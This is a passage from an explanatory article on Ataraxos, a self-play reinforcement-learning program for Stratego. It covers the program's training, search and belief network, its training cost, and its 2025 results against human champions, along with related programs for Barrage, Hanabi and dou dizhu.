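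The researchers hand-picked these clues, which strong human players look for. Ataraxos learned without any human games, but they gave it a good deal of human knowledge about which habits reveal a piece's identity.

The researchers trained the two networks separately, which let them choose a suitable design and settings for each. But neither network could learn without the other, because the setup network supplied the starting positions for the move network's games, and the results of those games showed which setups worked.

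### Learning from results and predictions

The setup network learns from the final result of each game, with a win counting as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose it has placed 20 pieces and predicts an average result of 0.1. If it wins, the next placement gets an advantage of 0.9 (1 − 0.1), and the update makes that placement more likely. If it loses, the advantage is −1.1, and the update makes the placement less likely. One game gives very little evidence about where a Sergeant should stand, but the luck averages out over millions of games.

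A placement also gets extra credit if the rest of the setup turns out less predictable than the network estimated. Without this bonus, training could settle on a handful of setups, and an opponent who had seen a few games would know where to look for the Flag.

The move network learns mostly from changes in its own predictions, because a self-play game lasts nearly 1,300 moves and learning from final results would be slow. Suppose a player attacks an unknown piece with a Scout, loses the Scout and discovers that the piece is the General. The network rated the position at 0.10 before the attack. It rates it at 0.20 on the player's next turn and settles at 0.12 on later turns. The program averages the ratings made after the attack, giving half the weight to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The average is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.16, which is 0.06 higher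 than the rating before the attack, so the attack has an advantage of 0.06. It gets this credit even if the player loses the game 600 moves later for an unrelated reason.

The credit is only as accurate as the predictions, which are poor at first. The predictions improve because the network also trains on a similar average, which includes the real result if the game has ended. Information about how games end therefore spreads from late positions to early ones.

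The program trains only on moves whose advantage, positive or negative, is in the largest quarter by size and is at least 0.01. A Stratego game contains a lot of shuffling that barely changes the predicted result, and the network probably has little to learn from it. Training on fewer moves made each round about 2.5 times faster. It also made the program learn more from the same number of games and end up stronger, though Sokota and colleagues don't claim to know why.

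Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) later found a similar saving in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program for a real-time strategy game in which players can't see the whole map, and halved the computation needed for each round of training by keeping only the moves with the highest advantage.

Training with a stricter draw rule also helped. The site that hosted the match declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but the researchers trained Ataraxos with a limit of 100. It then played better under the 200-move rule than it did when trained with that rule, perhaps because the shorter limit discouraged dawdling and so produced more useful games.

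### Strong regularisation first, weak regularisation later

The update to the move network is close to PPO, the general-purpose method that had done well in the 2025 comparison on smaller games. If a move had a probability of 10% when the program played it, PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push it above 12% or below 8% in that round. The update also penalizes moving away from the policy that played the games and caps the size of each adjustment to the network. A number called the learning rate scales every adjustment.

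A second penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy, called the magnet, as in magnetic mirror descent. The magnet picks a movable piece at random, then picks one of that piece's legal moves at random. If a player's only movable pieces are a Scout with 12 legal moves and a Miner with one, the magnet moves each piece half the time. If all 13 moves were equally likely, it would move the Scout 92% of the time.

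DeepNash's penalty changed the rewards, so departing from the reference policy late in a game also affected the value of earlier moves. Ataraxos applies its penalty only to the current decision, which is simpler and leaves the move network's predictions as plain estimates of who will win.

The training run went through about 42,000 rounds, or iterations, of playing and learning. The researchers reduced both the pull towards the magnet and the learning rate along the way, using formulas that depend only on the number of the iteration:

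| Iteration | Move network's learning rate | Pull towards the magnet | Bonus for varied setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0032 | 0.0063 |
| 42,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0021 | 0.0041 |

Suppose the magnet in magnetic mirror descent gives two moves equal probability, and one is worth 0.01 more than the other. By the formula for the settled policy, a pull of 0.05 would make the better move only about 1.2 times as likely as the other, while a pull of 0.0021 would make it more than 100 times as likely.

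Early in training, a difference of 0.01 between two moves means almost nothing, because it comes from games between two terrible players. A policy that settled on the apparently better move would soon stop trying the other, so a mistake would never be corrected. Strong regularisation keeps both moves in use. By the end of training, the predictions are much better, and regularisation of the same strength would force a good player to keep making moves it should have dropped.

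The updates have to shrink as the pull weakens, because a weak pull can't correct the overshooting that large updates cause. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent has the same requirement.

Sokota and colleagues compare the regularisation to a reserve of energy. When they reduced it too slowly, the program never played as well as it could have. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its choices became predictable. It could then learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

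The method follows a timetable fixed in advance and doesn't measure the policy's strength, although the Ataraxos paper describes it as adapting to that strength. Someone has to find a good timetable by trial and error, and another game might need a different one.

Training this way doesn't require the techniques that earlier programs used to reach equilibrium. Ataraxos doesn't store its old policies or train a network to imitate their average, as neural fictitious self-play does. Because it trains on games it has just played, it also doesn't need DeepNash's corrections for games played by an older version of the network.

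Ataraxos keeps a running average of the move network's parameters. After each iteration, the new average is 99.9% of the old one plus 0.1% of the current network, so it mostly reflects the last few thousand iterations. This works because the networks being averaged are successive versions of one network and differ only slightly. Averaging smooths out fluctuations between updates. The averaged network reached a representative level of play sooner than the latest network did, so the researchers could compare settings using shorter runs. Straka and colleagues also found that the averaged network consistently played better in their game.

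### A simulator on graphics processors

Self-play needs a program that keeps track of the board, works out the legal moves and applies the rules. The Ataraxos team wrote one that runs entirely on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run the neural networks. On a single Nvidia H100 GPU, it can make about 10 million moves a second.

Each GPU played 1,536 games in parallel. In each iteration, it played 202 moves in every game, trained on the results, and then resumed the games where they had stopped. With 16 GPUs, that is about 5 million moves per iteration. When a game ended, a new one started immediately, so after a while the games were all at different stages and each iteration included openings, middle games and endings.

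Memory was as much of a problem as speed. Describing one position takes nearly 500 ten-by-ten grids, or almost 50,000 numbers, which is about 100 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Each GPU produced 310,000 positions per iteration, so storing all their descriptions would have taken about 30 gigabytes. Most training systems would put them in the computer's main memory and copy them back to the GPU when needed, but copying is slow.

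The simulator stores only a compact record of each game and rebuilds the descriptions on the GPU when training needs them. Rebuilding a position was much faster than fetching a stored one. The simulator has to keep a history anyway, because the rules against chasing depend on earlier positions.

At its top speed, the simulator could have made all 208 billion moves of the training run on 16 GPUs in about 22 minutes, but the run took a week. Nearly all of that time went on running and training the networks, especially the move network. Applying the rules of Stratego no longer held up the learning, so an even faster simulator would have made little difference. Storing numbers in a less precise format made each iteration about three times faster, with no loss in strength.

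Speed mattered because the researchers chose to generate more training games rather than better moves in each game. AlphaZero and ReBeL had used search to choose better moves in their training games. Sokota and colleagues tried this for Stratego and found that it slowed the games too much to be worthwhile. The search Ataraxos uses in matches takes 1.26 seconds per move, so generating 208 billion moves that way on 16 GPUs would take about 500 years. A lighter search would be quicker but would still allow far fewer games. The researchers suspect that the number of games matters so much in Stratego because the program has to learn to play a huge variety of setups against one another.

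### The cost of training

The setup and move networks trained on 16 H100s for a week, starting at the end of May 2025, and the belief network then trained on four H100s for four days. That makes

16 × 7 × 24 + 4 × 4 × 24 = 2,688 + 384 = 3,072 processor-hours.

Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost at less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, which is consistent with a rental price of up to $2.60 an hour. They estimated that DeepNash cost at least $3 million, or about 375 times as much.

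The two programs also differ in how many games they needed:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Finished training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Positions from those games | 5 to 10 trillion | 208 billion |
| Processors for self-play training | 1,024 | 16 |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, plus 4 days for the belief network |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

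DeepNash played about 34 times as many games as Ataraxos. The gap in training data is even wider, because Ataraxos discarded at least three quarters of its moves before training. That left at most 52 billion moves, or about a hundredth of DeepNash's total.

Part of the saving came from better hardware. DeepNash trained on chips several years older than the H100, and newer chips generally do more work per dollar, even at the 2025 prices the estimate uses for both. But hardware can't explain why Ataraxos needed so many fewer games. That must come from the learning method, the richer description of each position, or both, and no experiment separates their effects.

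Like the estimate for DeepNash, the $8,000 leaves out salaries and trial runs. The researchers used the trial runs to choose the regularisation schedule, the size of the networks and dozens of other settings. Another group could now repeat the final run for a few thousand dollars, but developing the method cost more.

### Estimating the hidden pieces

Ataraxos could play with the first two networks alone, choosing each move at random according to the move network's probabilities. That takes about four milliseconds per move. In a match it also searches, which requires plausible guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces.

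Like DeepNash, Ataraxos doesn't estimate the hidden pieces during self-play training. The researchers trained the belief network last, once the policy was finished and they could generate as many games as they liked between copies of it. In each game the network received one player's view of a position, and training raised the probability it assigned to the true identities of the other player's pieces.

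The belief network assigns identities to the hidden pieces one at a time, and each assignment depends on the earlier ones. Once it has assigned the Flag to one piece, it can give every other piece zero probability of being the Flag. If it assigned each identity independently, the resulting army could have two Flags or none.

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers gives the probability of the whole arrangement. At the start of a game, 40 answers are enough to give a probability for any of the 1.4 × 10^33 setups. In a sense, the network contains a belief about all of them, but the program only draws examples from that belief and never has to list the probability of every setup.

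### Searching before each move

Ataraxos's search divides 1,000 rollouts, or simulated continuations, among the legal moves. With 20 legal moves, it draws 1,000/20 = 50 possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network, and with 40 it draws 25.

For each arrangement, the simulator tries each of the 20 moves and follows it with 39 more, which the move network chooses for both sides. The move network then predicts the game's result from the position reached. A move's value is the average of its 50 predictions. The simulator tests all 20 moves on the same 50 arrangements, so a lucky draw of weak enemy pieces can't favour one move over another.

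Ataraxos can look much further ahead than the older programs because it follows only 1,000 lines, sampling one continuation after the first move instead of trying them all. DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash didn't use search because game tree search doesn't scale well enough for Stratego. Ataraxos is consistent with that claim, since it doesn't search a tree.

The method resembles the old technique of guessing the hidden pieces, searching and averaging, except that in Ataraxos's rollouts the move network chooses each side's moves using only what that side would know. In the earlier example of Red's Major next to a Captain and a Bomb, the simulated Red still doesn't know which piece is which, so it hits the Bomb about as often as in a real game. The rollouts therefore reflect the benefit of scouting first.

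Bluffs work for the same reason. The simulated opponent can't see the ranks of Ataraxos's pieces, so it may retreat from a Scout that has been played like a Marshal.

Once it has the averages, the search doesn't just play the move with the highest one. It takes one step of magnetic mirror descent from the move network's probabilities. Suppose there are three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rollouts give them values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0. With a step size of 5, and leaving out the pull towards the magnet, the calculation is:

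| Move | Before the search | Value | Weight | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 × e^0.5 = 0.99 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.30 × e^2 = 2.22 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.03 |

Move B becomes the most likely choice, but A still has a probability of almost one third. Ataraxos then picks a move at random according to these probabilities.

Ataraxos actually uses a step size of 50, ten times the one in this example, so it reacts just as strongly to differences a tenth as large. If the three moves had values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0, and the magnet treated them alike, its settings would give them probabilities of 31%, 65% and 4%. The pull towards the magnet is 0.002, almost exactly its value at the end of training. The pull towards the existing policy is only a fifth as strong as in training, so the policy can change more.

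Sokota and colleagues give two reasons why the bigger change is safe. A training update alters the network's behaviour everywhere, including in positions it wasn't meant to affect, while the search changes the probabilities for only one position. The search also estimates values from many rollouts, whereas training evaluates a move from a single game.

Ataraxos discards the new probabilities after each move. It doesn't learn during a game or between games. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the 2025 match, describes Ataraxos's strategy as fixed.

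### Why a few dozen guesses can be enough

Gabriele Farina, the senior researcher on the project, told Zewe that Stratego involves "an explosion of possible universes". The error in an average over 50 guessed arrangements depends on the number of guesses and how much their results vary, not on how small a share of the 10^33 possible arrangements they cover. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of 100 million as for a city of one million.

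Sampling alone would not have made the poker methods work for Stratego, because they have to plan for every hand a player might hold. Ataraxos did most of this planning in training, when it learned to play all kinds of setups at once, so its search only has to improve slightly on the learned strategy for the setup it actually has.

The belief network learned from games in which both players were Ataraxos, so its guesses are right for an opponent who arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos does. In the earlier example of an unmoved piece next to a Major, the chance of a Bomb was 43% with a nervous Red and 21% with a calmer one. If Ataraxos plays like the nervous Red and its human opponent plays like the calmer one, the piece will be a Bomb in about 21 of the 50 guesses, when it should be a Bomb in about 11. Ataraxos would then attack the piece too rarely and bring up a Miner too often. Drawing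 50,000 guesses would reduce the random error but not this bias.

This kind of mistake does less harm than it seems to, because a player near equilibrium doesn't need to know the opponent's habits to be safe. By assuming that the opponent plays as it does, Ataraxos gives up the chance to exploit this person's calmness, but it doesn't necessarily become easier to beat. The same assumption underlies the future moves in the rollouts and the network's prediction at the end, so the search does roughly what one more round of self-play training would do, whoever the opponent is.

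Positions that self-play would almost never reach are more dangerous. A person might put the Flag somewhere the setup network never does, or march a piece across the board in a way not seen in training. The belief network then has not trained on anything similar, and its guesses could be badly wrong in either direction. To make it more robust, the researchers used dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the signals in parts of the network during training. This makes the network less likely to rely on a single narrow clue that an unusual opponent might not provide.

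The simulated opponent also plays as if Ataraxos followed the move network's policy, although Ataraxos actually chooses its moves by search. Keeping each search close to that policy limits the mismatch.

### How much the search adds

Sokota and colleagues tested the search with different settings and expressed the results as Elo ratings. The first row is the move network on its own, and the second is the version that played in the match:

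| Version | Depth in moves | Rollouts | Seconds per move | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | none | none | 0.004 | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
| Match settings | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |
| Shallower | 10 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 2189 | 2165 to 2215 |
| Fewer rollouts | 40 | 200 | 0.50 | 2189 | 2164 to 2216 |
| Shallower, with fewer rollouts | 10 | 200 | 0.26 | 2169 | 2153 to 2186 |
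| No pull towards the magnet | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2174 | 2138 to 2215 |
| Stronger pull towards the move network | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2160 | 2124 to 2201 |
| No pull towards the move network | 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 1733 | 1701 to 1761 |

With the settings used in the match, search added 123 Elo points. A player with that lead scores about 67%, so search helps substantially, but Ataraxos had most of its strength without it. Even the search that used the least compute added 74 points. In a position with 20 legal moves, it would use only about ten guesses at the hidden pieces.

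The benefit of searching deeper or with more rollouts is less certain. The ratings rise in the expected order, but the intervals for the match settings overlap with those for every other search except the last. The magnet's benefit is also uncertain. It seems to help, but the gain might be anywhere from a few points to a hundred.

The last row shows a clear effect. Without the pull towards the move network, the search made Ataraxos 362 points worse than no search at all. The only change is that the program acts more strongly on the same rollouts and values. With only the magnet's weak pull left, a move that scores 0.01 higher than another becomes about 150 times as likely, so the program nearly always plays the highest-scoring move.

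Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search fits itself to quirks of the move network. It finds the move that works best against the move network as it behaves in the rollouts, and that move may be bad against anyone else. In the small bluffing game, too, always playing the best move after a search made Red easier to exploit. Rollouts and a good belief network would therefore not have been enough to make search work in Stratego without the restrained update.

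The researchers rated their networks by results against a fixed reference program, and they warn that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly. Because good players randomise so much, the gap between two of them can be smaller than their results against a third player suggest. Ataraxos with search might therefore score less than 67% in a direct match against its move network alone. Ratings against a program also don't measure exploitability, or how much the search helps against people. Ataraxos used search throughout its match with Niemeijer, so there is no result against a human without search to compare.

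The researchers also removed parts of the training, though they ran each version only once. With a single GPU, the program improved along a similar curve but stayed much weaker. When they also replaced the setup network with random setups, progress flattened out. Random setups are weak, and they also train the move network against opponents whose pieces could be anywhere, which makes it worse at inferring where each piece is.

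Ataraxos could have searched for longer in the match. Each player had three free seconds per move on top of a 15-minute reserve, and Ataraxos's search took 1.26 seconds on average. But more time would help only up to a point, because extra rollouts make the values more accurate but the program still takes just one step from the move network's policy. Chess programs don't have this limit, because they can keep extending their search tree. Sokota and colleagues suggest that a stronger search might borrow from the method behind Obscuro, which keeps working on the same part of the game until its time runs out.

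## Ataraxos against the champions, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, a few weeks after its training ended, Ataraxos played 20 games online against Pim Niemeijer. Niemeijer has won four world championships, the most of any active player and tied for the most ever. He also holds the records for Dutch national titles (15), online world titles (two) and time as the top-ranked player (over 600 weeks). George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, calls Niemeijer "the best Stratego player ever".

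Sokota and colleagues chose a long series because luck decides more games between good players in Stratego than in chess, so a short match would have proved little. They also wanted Niemeijer to have a real chance of finding weaknesses. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, and spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

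Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, scoring 85% with a draw counted as half a win. Niemeijer earned $1,300. AtaraxosAI has published videos of all 20 games.

### How much 20 games can prove

If the two players were equally good, each game with a winner would be like a coin toss, and the 16 such games would have 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely outcomes. Ataraxos wins all 16 games in one of these outcomes and exactly 15 in another 16. Its chance of winning at least 15 is therefore 17/65,536, or about 0.00026.

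This calculation ignores the draws and assumes that no game affects the next. Sokota and colleagues concede that the real games were far from independent, since Niemeijer could learn from each one and adapt. Depending on how well a new approach worked, he might have won or lost several games in a row, and such streaks make lopsided scores more likely than they would be with coin tosses.

A second measure in their 2025 preprint allows for this. It uses an imaginary gambler who, before each game, splits all their money between a win for Ataraxos and a win for Niemeijer. The money on the correct result doubles, and the gambler loses the rest. A draw changes nothing. The first bet puts two thirds on Ataraxos. Later bets depend on the record so far but never favour Niemeijer. After nine straight wins for Ataraxos, about 97% of the money goes on Ataraxos.

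If the gambler starts with $1, the first win leaves $1.33 and the second $2.22. After 15 wins and one loss, the gambler has about $406, no matter which game after the first was lost. If Niemeijer were at least as likely to win each game as to lose it, whatever had happened before, these bets could not make money on average, and the chance of finishing with 406 times the stake would be at most 1 in 406, or about 0.25%.

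Sokota and colleagues give a higher figure, more than 2,000 times the stake. Their formula produces that figure only if each bet is set using the result of the game being bet on, which looks like a mistake. Even the lower figure is strong evidence that Ataraxos was the better player, and that evidence doesn't depend on the games being independent.

The size of the gap is much less certain. If the games were independent, a score of 85% would be consistent with a true score from about 72% to 97%. That corresponds to a lead of about 160 to 600 Elo points, with a central estimate of 300.

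The results don't show whether Niemeijer was learning to beat Ataraxos. The program won the first four games and scored 81% in the other 16, where he got his one win and four draws. But if those five results had been spread at random over the 20 games, there would have been about a 28% chance that none fell in the first four.

### Forty games at the world championship

On 1 to 3 August 2025, people attending the Stratego world championship could play Ataraxos in a demonstration outside the competition. It won 38 of 40 games and lost two. DeepNash had played in a similar demonstration in 2023.

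| Program and event | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer, 2025 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% | 72% to 97% |
| Ataraxos at the world championship, 2025 | 38 | 0 | 2 | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| DeepNash at the world championship, 2023 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 68% | 49% to 82% |

The 40 games covered a wider range of opponents and styles than the series with Niemeijer. They are weaker evidence of how Ataraxos performs against the very best players, because the total combines games against strong entrants with games against anyone else who wanted to play.

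None of these challengers' 40 games ended in a draw. If they had drawn as often as Niemeijer did, in one game out of five, the chance of having no draws would have been about 1 in 7,500. Drawing with Ataraxos seems to take a very strong player. The program also draws far more often against itself than people do against each other, although its training games ended after 100 moves without a battle, which made draws easier to reach.

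### Setups

Sokota and colleagues collected players' comments on how Ataraxos differs from strong humans. Its setups are more aggressive, with valuable pieces at or near the front. It puts Bombs in the two rows nearest the enemy more often than people do, and it more often hides the Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. Its setups are also less predictable.

The corner Flags and the forward Bombs may be connected. A Flag in the corner has two neighbouring squares instead of the three it would have elsewhere on the back row, so two Bombs can enclose it. That leaves four Bombs for the rest of the board.

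A Bomb at the front can also protect the pieces around it. If an opponent knew that Ataraxos never put Bombs there, their Marshal could attack unmoved front-row pieces with no risk of hitting a Bomb. With one Bomb among the ten front-row pieces, a Marshal attacking one at random has a 10% chance of hitting it. By the piece values in Schadd's program, that is an average loss of 40 points, the value of four Scouts.

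DeepNash seldom put Bombs on the front row, although it too learned without human games, so self-play evidently doesn't lead every program to the same style. The difference could mean that several styles are about equally good, or that DeepNash had not finished improving.

### Bluffs and gambles

Players say that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do but tries others that people consider much too risky. The small bluffing game suggests one reason both could be correct. In that game, Red loses 1 by retreating from a threat and wins or loses 3 by standing, and Blue should bluff with half of its weak pieces.

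Now replace the 3 with any larger or smaller stake L. Red loses the same by standing or retreating when

L(1 − b)/(1 + b) = 1, so b = (L − 1)/(L + 1).

Blue should bluff with only 20% of its weak pieces when the stake is 1.5, but with 71% of them when it is 6. The higher stake makes bluffing more dangerous, but it also makes standing up to a real threat more dangerous, so at a stake of 6 Red retreats six times in seven at equilibrium. A player who judges the bluff only by what it could lose will use it too rarely. If only the weak piece's possible loss grew and the strong piece gained no more than before, Blue should bluff less. The players didn't say which bluffs they had in mind, so this is only a possible explanation.

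Opponents also find Ataraxos's pieces hard to identify. A move reveals something about a piece only if the player would make it more often with some pieces than with others. For example, if a player is as likely to leave a movable piece beside an enemy Major as to leave a Bomb there, leaving a piece there doesn't reveal whether it is a Bomb.

Some players call the program's gambles arrogant, meaning that they show too little respect for the opponent. Others say Ataraxos seems unnaturally lucky, with the right pieces always in the right places. Good estimates of the odds could give the same impression. Suppose a player thinks a certain kind of gamble works half the time, but the ones Ataraxos chooses work 70% of the time. The player would expect at least four of five such gambles to succeed only 19% of the time, but would see this happen 53% of the time.

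### Patience, draws and endgames

Ataraxos keeps its Scouts longer than most people do. Scouts are useful late in the game, when fewer pieces block their way across the board. If the Flag must be one of two unmoved pieces and the other is a Bomb, a Scout that attacks either one will capture the Flag and win, or hit the Bomb and reveal that the other piece is the Flag.

The program is also more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening, as it did in Game 11 against Niemeijer. If every way of making progress has a negative expected result, moving pieces back and forth until the 200-move rule ends the game is better, because a draw is worth 0.

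That choice makes sense against an equal opponent, but it may have hurt Ataraxos's results against Niemeijer. Its network estimates how a position would turn out if both sides played like Ataraxos. Against Niemeijer, Ataraxos averaged 0.7 a game over the series, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A position that is slightly bad against a copy of itself could still have been good against him, so playing on might have been better.

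When Ataraxos is behind, it slows the game by stalling and harassing the opponent's pieces, which some players find rude. A draw raises a losing player's expected result by up to one point, as much as a win does for a player who starts level. The player who is ahead has to bring about a battle at least once every 200 moves, and every battle with an unknown piece carries some risk.

Players also praise Ataraxos for its defence, its long-term positioning and its play when the opponent knows more about the hidden pieces than it does. They say it punishes mistakes, handles the change from middle game to endgame well, and turns good positions into wins and bad ones into draws or even wins. Ataraxos receives a permanent record of each piece's behaviour, which may help it in long games, but no experiment has tested this.

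The 20 games averaged 612 moves, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 165 to 1,420. That average falls between the 318 moves for games between people in Schadd's database and the nearly 1,300 for Ataraxos's games against itself, as one might expect when a person plays Ataraxos.

Long games may also favour a program because they leave less time per move and a program doesn't get tired. With a 15-minute reserve and three free seconds per move, Niemeijer had at most about six seconds a move in a game of average length and just over four in the longest game. Ataraxos needed little more than one second a move.

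### Is Ataraxos superhuman?

Only one leading player has faced Ataraxos in a long series of full Stratego, and Niemeijer's career titles don't prove that he was the strongest player in July 2025. Other players also win the world championship. Omroep Brabant's *Sem (22) is wereldkampioen Stratego* (2026) reports that Sem van Geffen, a 22-year-old Dutch player, won it for the first time in Leiden in summer 2026, as his father and brother had before him.

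Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, thinks the margins between top players are very small because nobody can play the game without taking risks. This suggests that the choice of opponent mattered little. Suppose another player was 100 Elo points stronger than Niemeijer, enough to score 64% against him. Ataraxos would still be expected to score 76% against that player if it led Niemeijer by 300 points, and about 59% if it led him by only 160, the lowest plausible figure.

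Elo ratings predict results from overall strength alone, which may not work in Stratego. A player with an unusual style could trouble Ataraxos more than a stronger player with a familiar one. The 38 wins at the world championship make this less likely, but one or two games would give each opponent little time to develop a plan against Ataraxos.

Niemeijer did have that time. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought Ataraxos had a large handicap because its opponent could adapt and it could not. His opinion carries extra weight because he co-wrote the paper on DeepNash, the rival program. The conditions were also much harder than in DeepNash's games on Gravon, where people didn't know they were playing a program.

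Ataraxos's strategy is fixed but not predictable, because it chooses its setups and moves at random. Niemeijer could look for a large, recurring mistake, but 20 games are too few to measure most habits. For example, Ataraxos encloses its Flag in Bombs about two thirds of the time, which would usually mean between 9 and 17 enclosed Flags in 20 games. If it did so only half the time, the usual range would be 6 to 14, so a count of 12 would be consistent with either rate.

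The match was also played on a fast clock, so the results establish Ataraxos's superiority only at that speed. The time limits were the defaults on Strategus, and Niemeijer had won two online world titles, so he was probably used to playing quickly. But a player with several minutes to go back over odd moves, as De Boer once did, might do better.

There is also no direct comparison with DeepNash, because DeepMind said the program's code no longer worked. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting a report by Ars Technica, still calls Ataraxos much stronger, and the indirect evidence supports this. DeepNash lost to Niemeijer in its 2023 demonstration and won 68% of its games there, while Ataraxos won 95% two years later. If the two programs and the two groups of opponents had been equally strong, luck would have produced a gap that large in Ataraxos's favour only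 about four times in a thousand. The groups may have differed in strength, but only a big difference would explain the gap.

The claim that Ataraxos is superhuman depends on results against people, so the lack of a match against DeepNash doesn't weaken it. The evidence is at least as good as it was for the landmark programs in chess and Go. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by 4 to 1 in 2016. Ataraxos won by a wider margin over more games, in a game where the weaker player is more likely to win by luck.

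Sokota and colleagues go further and call Ataraxos's level "vastly superhuman". That claim is harder to judge because we don't know what a perfect player would score against Niemeijer. Ataraxos is already close to the limit if a perfect player would score 90%, but it could still improve a lot if the figure is 99%.

Sokota and colleagues saved copies of Ataraxos every 2,000 training iterations and had each pair of copies play at least 2,000 games. The later copies generally beat the earlier ones, so training had not obviously gone in circles. But these were all versions of one program, and they had learned to play against opponents like themselves. An opponent trained only to beat Ataraxos could look for weaknesses over millions of games instead of 20, and such opponents have found serious weaknesses in superhuman programs for other games.

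## What carries over to other games of hidden information, and what does not

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to build programs for three other games, and called all of the programs Ataraxos. The games are Barrage, the short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side; Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own; and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against one.

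Each program combines regularised self-play with a belief network and a search before each move, but the settings differ. In full Stratego, the pull towards the magnet fell by about 96% during training, while the schedule for Hanabi reduced the corresponding bonus for randomness by only about a fifth. The method is general, but it still needs tuning for each game.

### Barrage Stratego

The Barrage program played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players, each of whom had won two Barrage world championships. The belief network was still training when the matches began, so the program played the first three series without search. Each player had five minutes, plus one free second per move.

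| Opponent | World ranking | Search | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 4 | 17 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 2 | 12 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 3 | 21 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |

Altogether the program won 122 games and lost 64. If the players were equally good and the games independent, it would do that well about once in 77,000 attempts. The first series against Niemeijer proves little on its own, because an equal player would win at least 26 of the 47 decisive games about 28% of the time. In the series with search, an equal player would match the program's result or better it 0.8% of the time.

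Search seems to have helped, but luck alone would produce a gain of 12 percentage points about one time in ten. On the other hand, Niemeijer played 50 games against the same setup network before he faced the version with search, so he should have found the second series easier.

The overall score of 64.5% is well below the 85% that Ataraxos scored against Niemeijer in the full game. Sokota and colleagues say that chance plays a larger part in individual Barrage games, and the program played three of the four series without search. The result is still a big advance on the tree-search programs of 2022, which could not beat intermediate players at Barrage.

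The program for the smaller game is simpler than the one for full Stratego. Its move network has 6.1 million parameters instead of 14.7 million, and its search looks ten moves ahead instead of 40. In training, the program evaluated each move only by its prediction on the player's next turn, without averaging in later predictions. Training the networks took 1,200 processor-hours on H100s, compared with 3,072 for full Stratego.

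### Hanabi and dou dizhu

Hanabi has no opponent to bluff, but it has plenty of hidden information. With five players there are more than 5 × 10^27 possible deals. The team scores up to 25 points, and Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each number of players:

| Players | Average score without search | Average score when all search | Perfect games without search | Perfect games when all search |
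|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

With search, the program set a record for each number of players. For two players, it used about a hundredth of the computation behind the previous record. Each policy network trained for two days on a single GPU, and each belief network for one more day.

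With five players, the average score rose from 23.49 to 24.01 when one player searched, then to 24.21, 24.34, 24.39 and 24.41 as the others joined in. More searching players did not guarantee a higher score, because a partner who also searches departs from the trained policy, and large departures could lower the score in the 2023 tests. The departures here were evidently small enough to avoid this, though the last gain, from four searching players to five, is too small to distinguish from chance.

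In dou dizhu, a landlord plays against two peasants and starts with more cards than either of them. A player wins by getting rid of all their cards, and the peasants win or lose together, but neither can see the other's hand. The belief network goes through the unseen cards from highest rank to lowest and estimates which of the other two players holds each one. A single turn can combine many cards, so the program builds its play in small steps and searches at each one, using about 200 rollouts.

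Peasants had the advantage in these tests, so a fair comparison requires each program to play both roles. Ataraxos won an average of 0.855 points a deal as the peasants against PerfectDou, the best earlier program, and lost 0.456 as the landlord, for an average gain of 0.199 over both roles. It beat an older program, DouZero, by 0.350. Without search, its margin over PerfectDou was 0.152, so most of its strength again came from self-play.

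Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants, but the evidence is thin. In games against its own policy network, search gained 0.120 points for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, each with a standard error of almost 0.04. Against PerfectDou, it gained 0.044 for the peasants and 0.051 for the landlord.

None of these card-game results involved human players. The dou dizhu results come from games against other programs, and the Hanabi scores come from teams in which every player was a copy of the same program.

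### Generals.io with fewer special techniques

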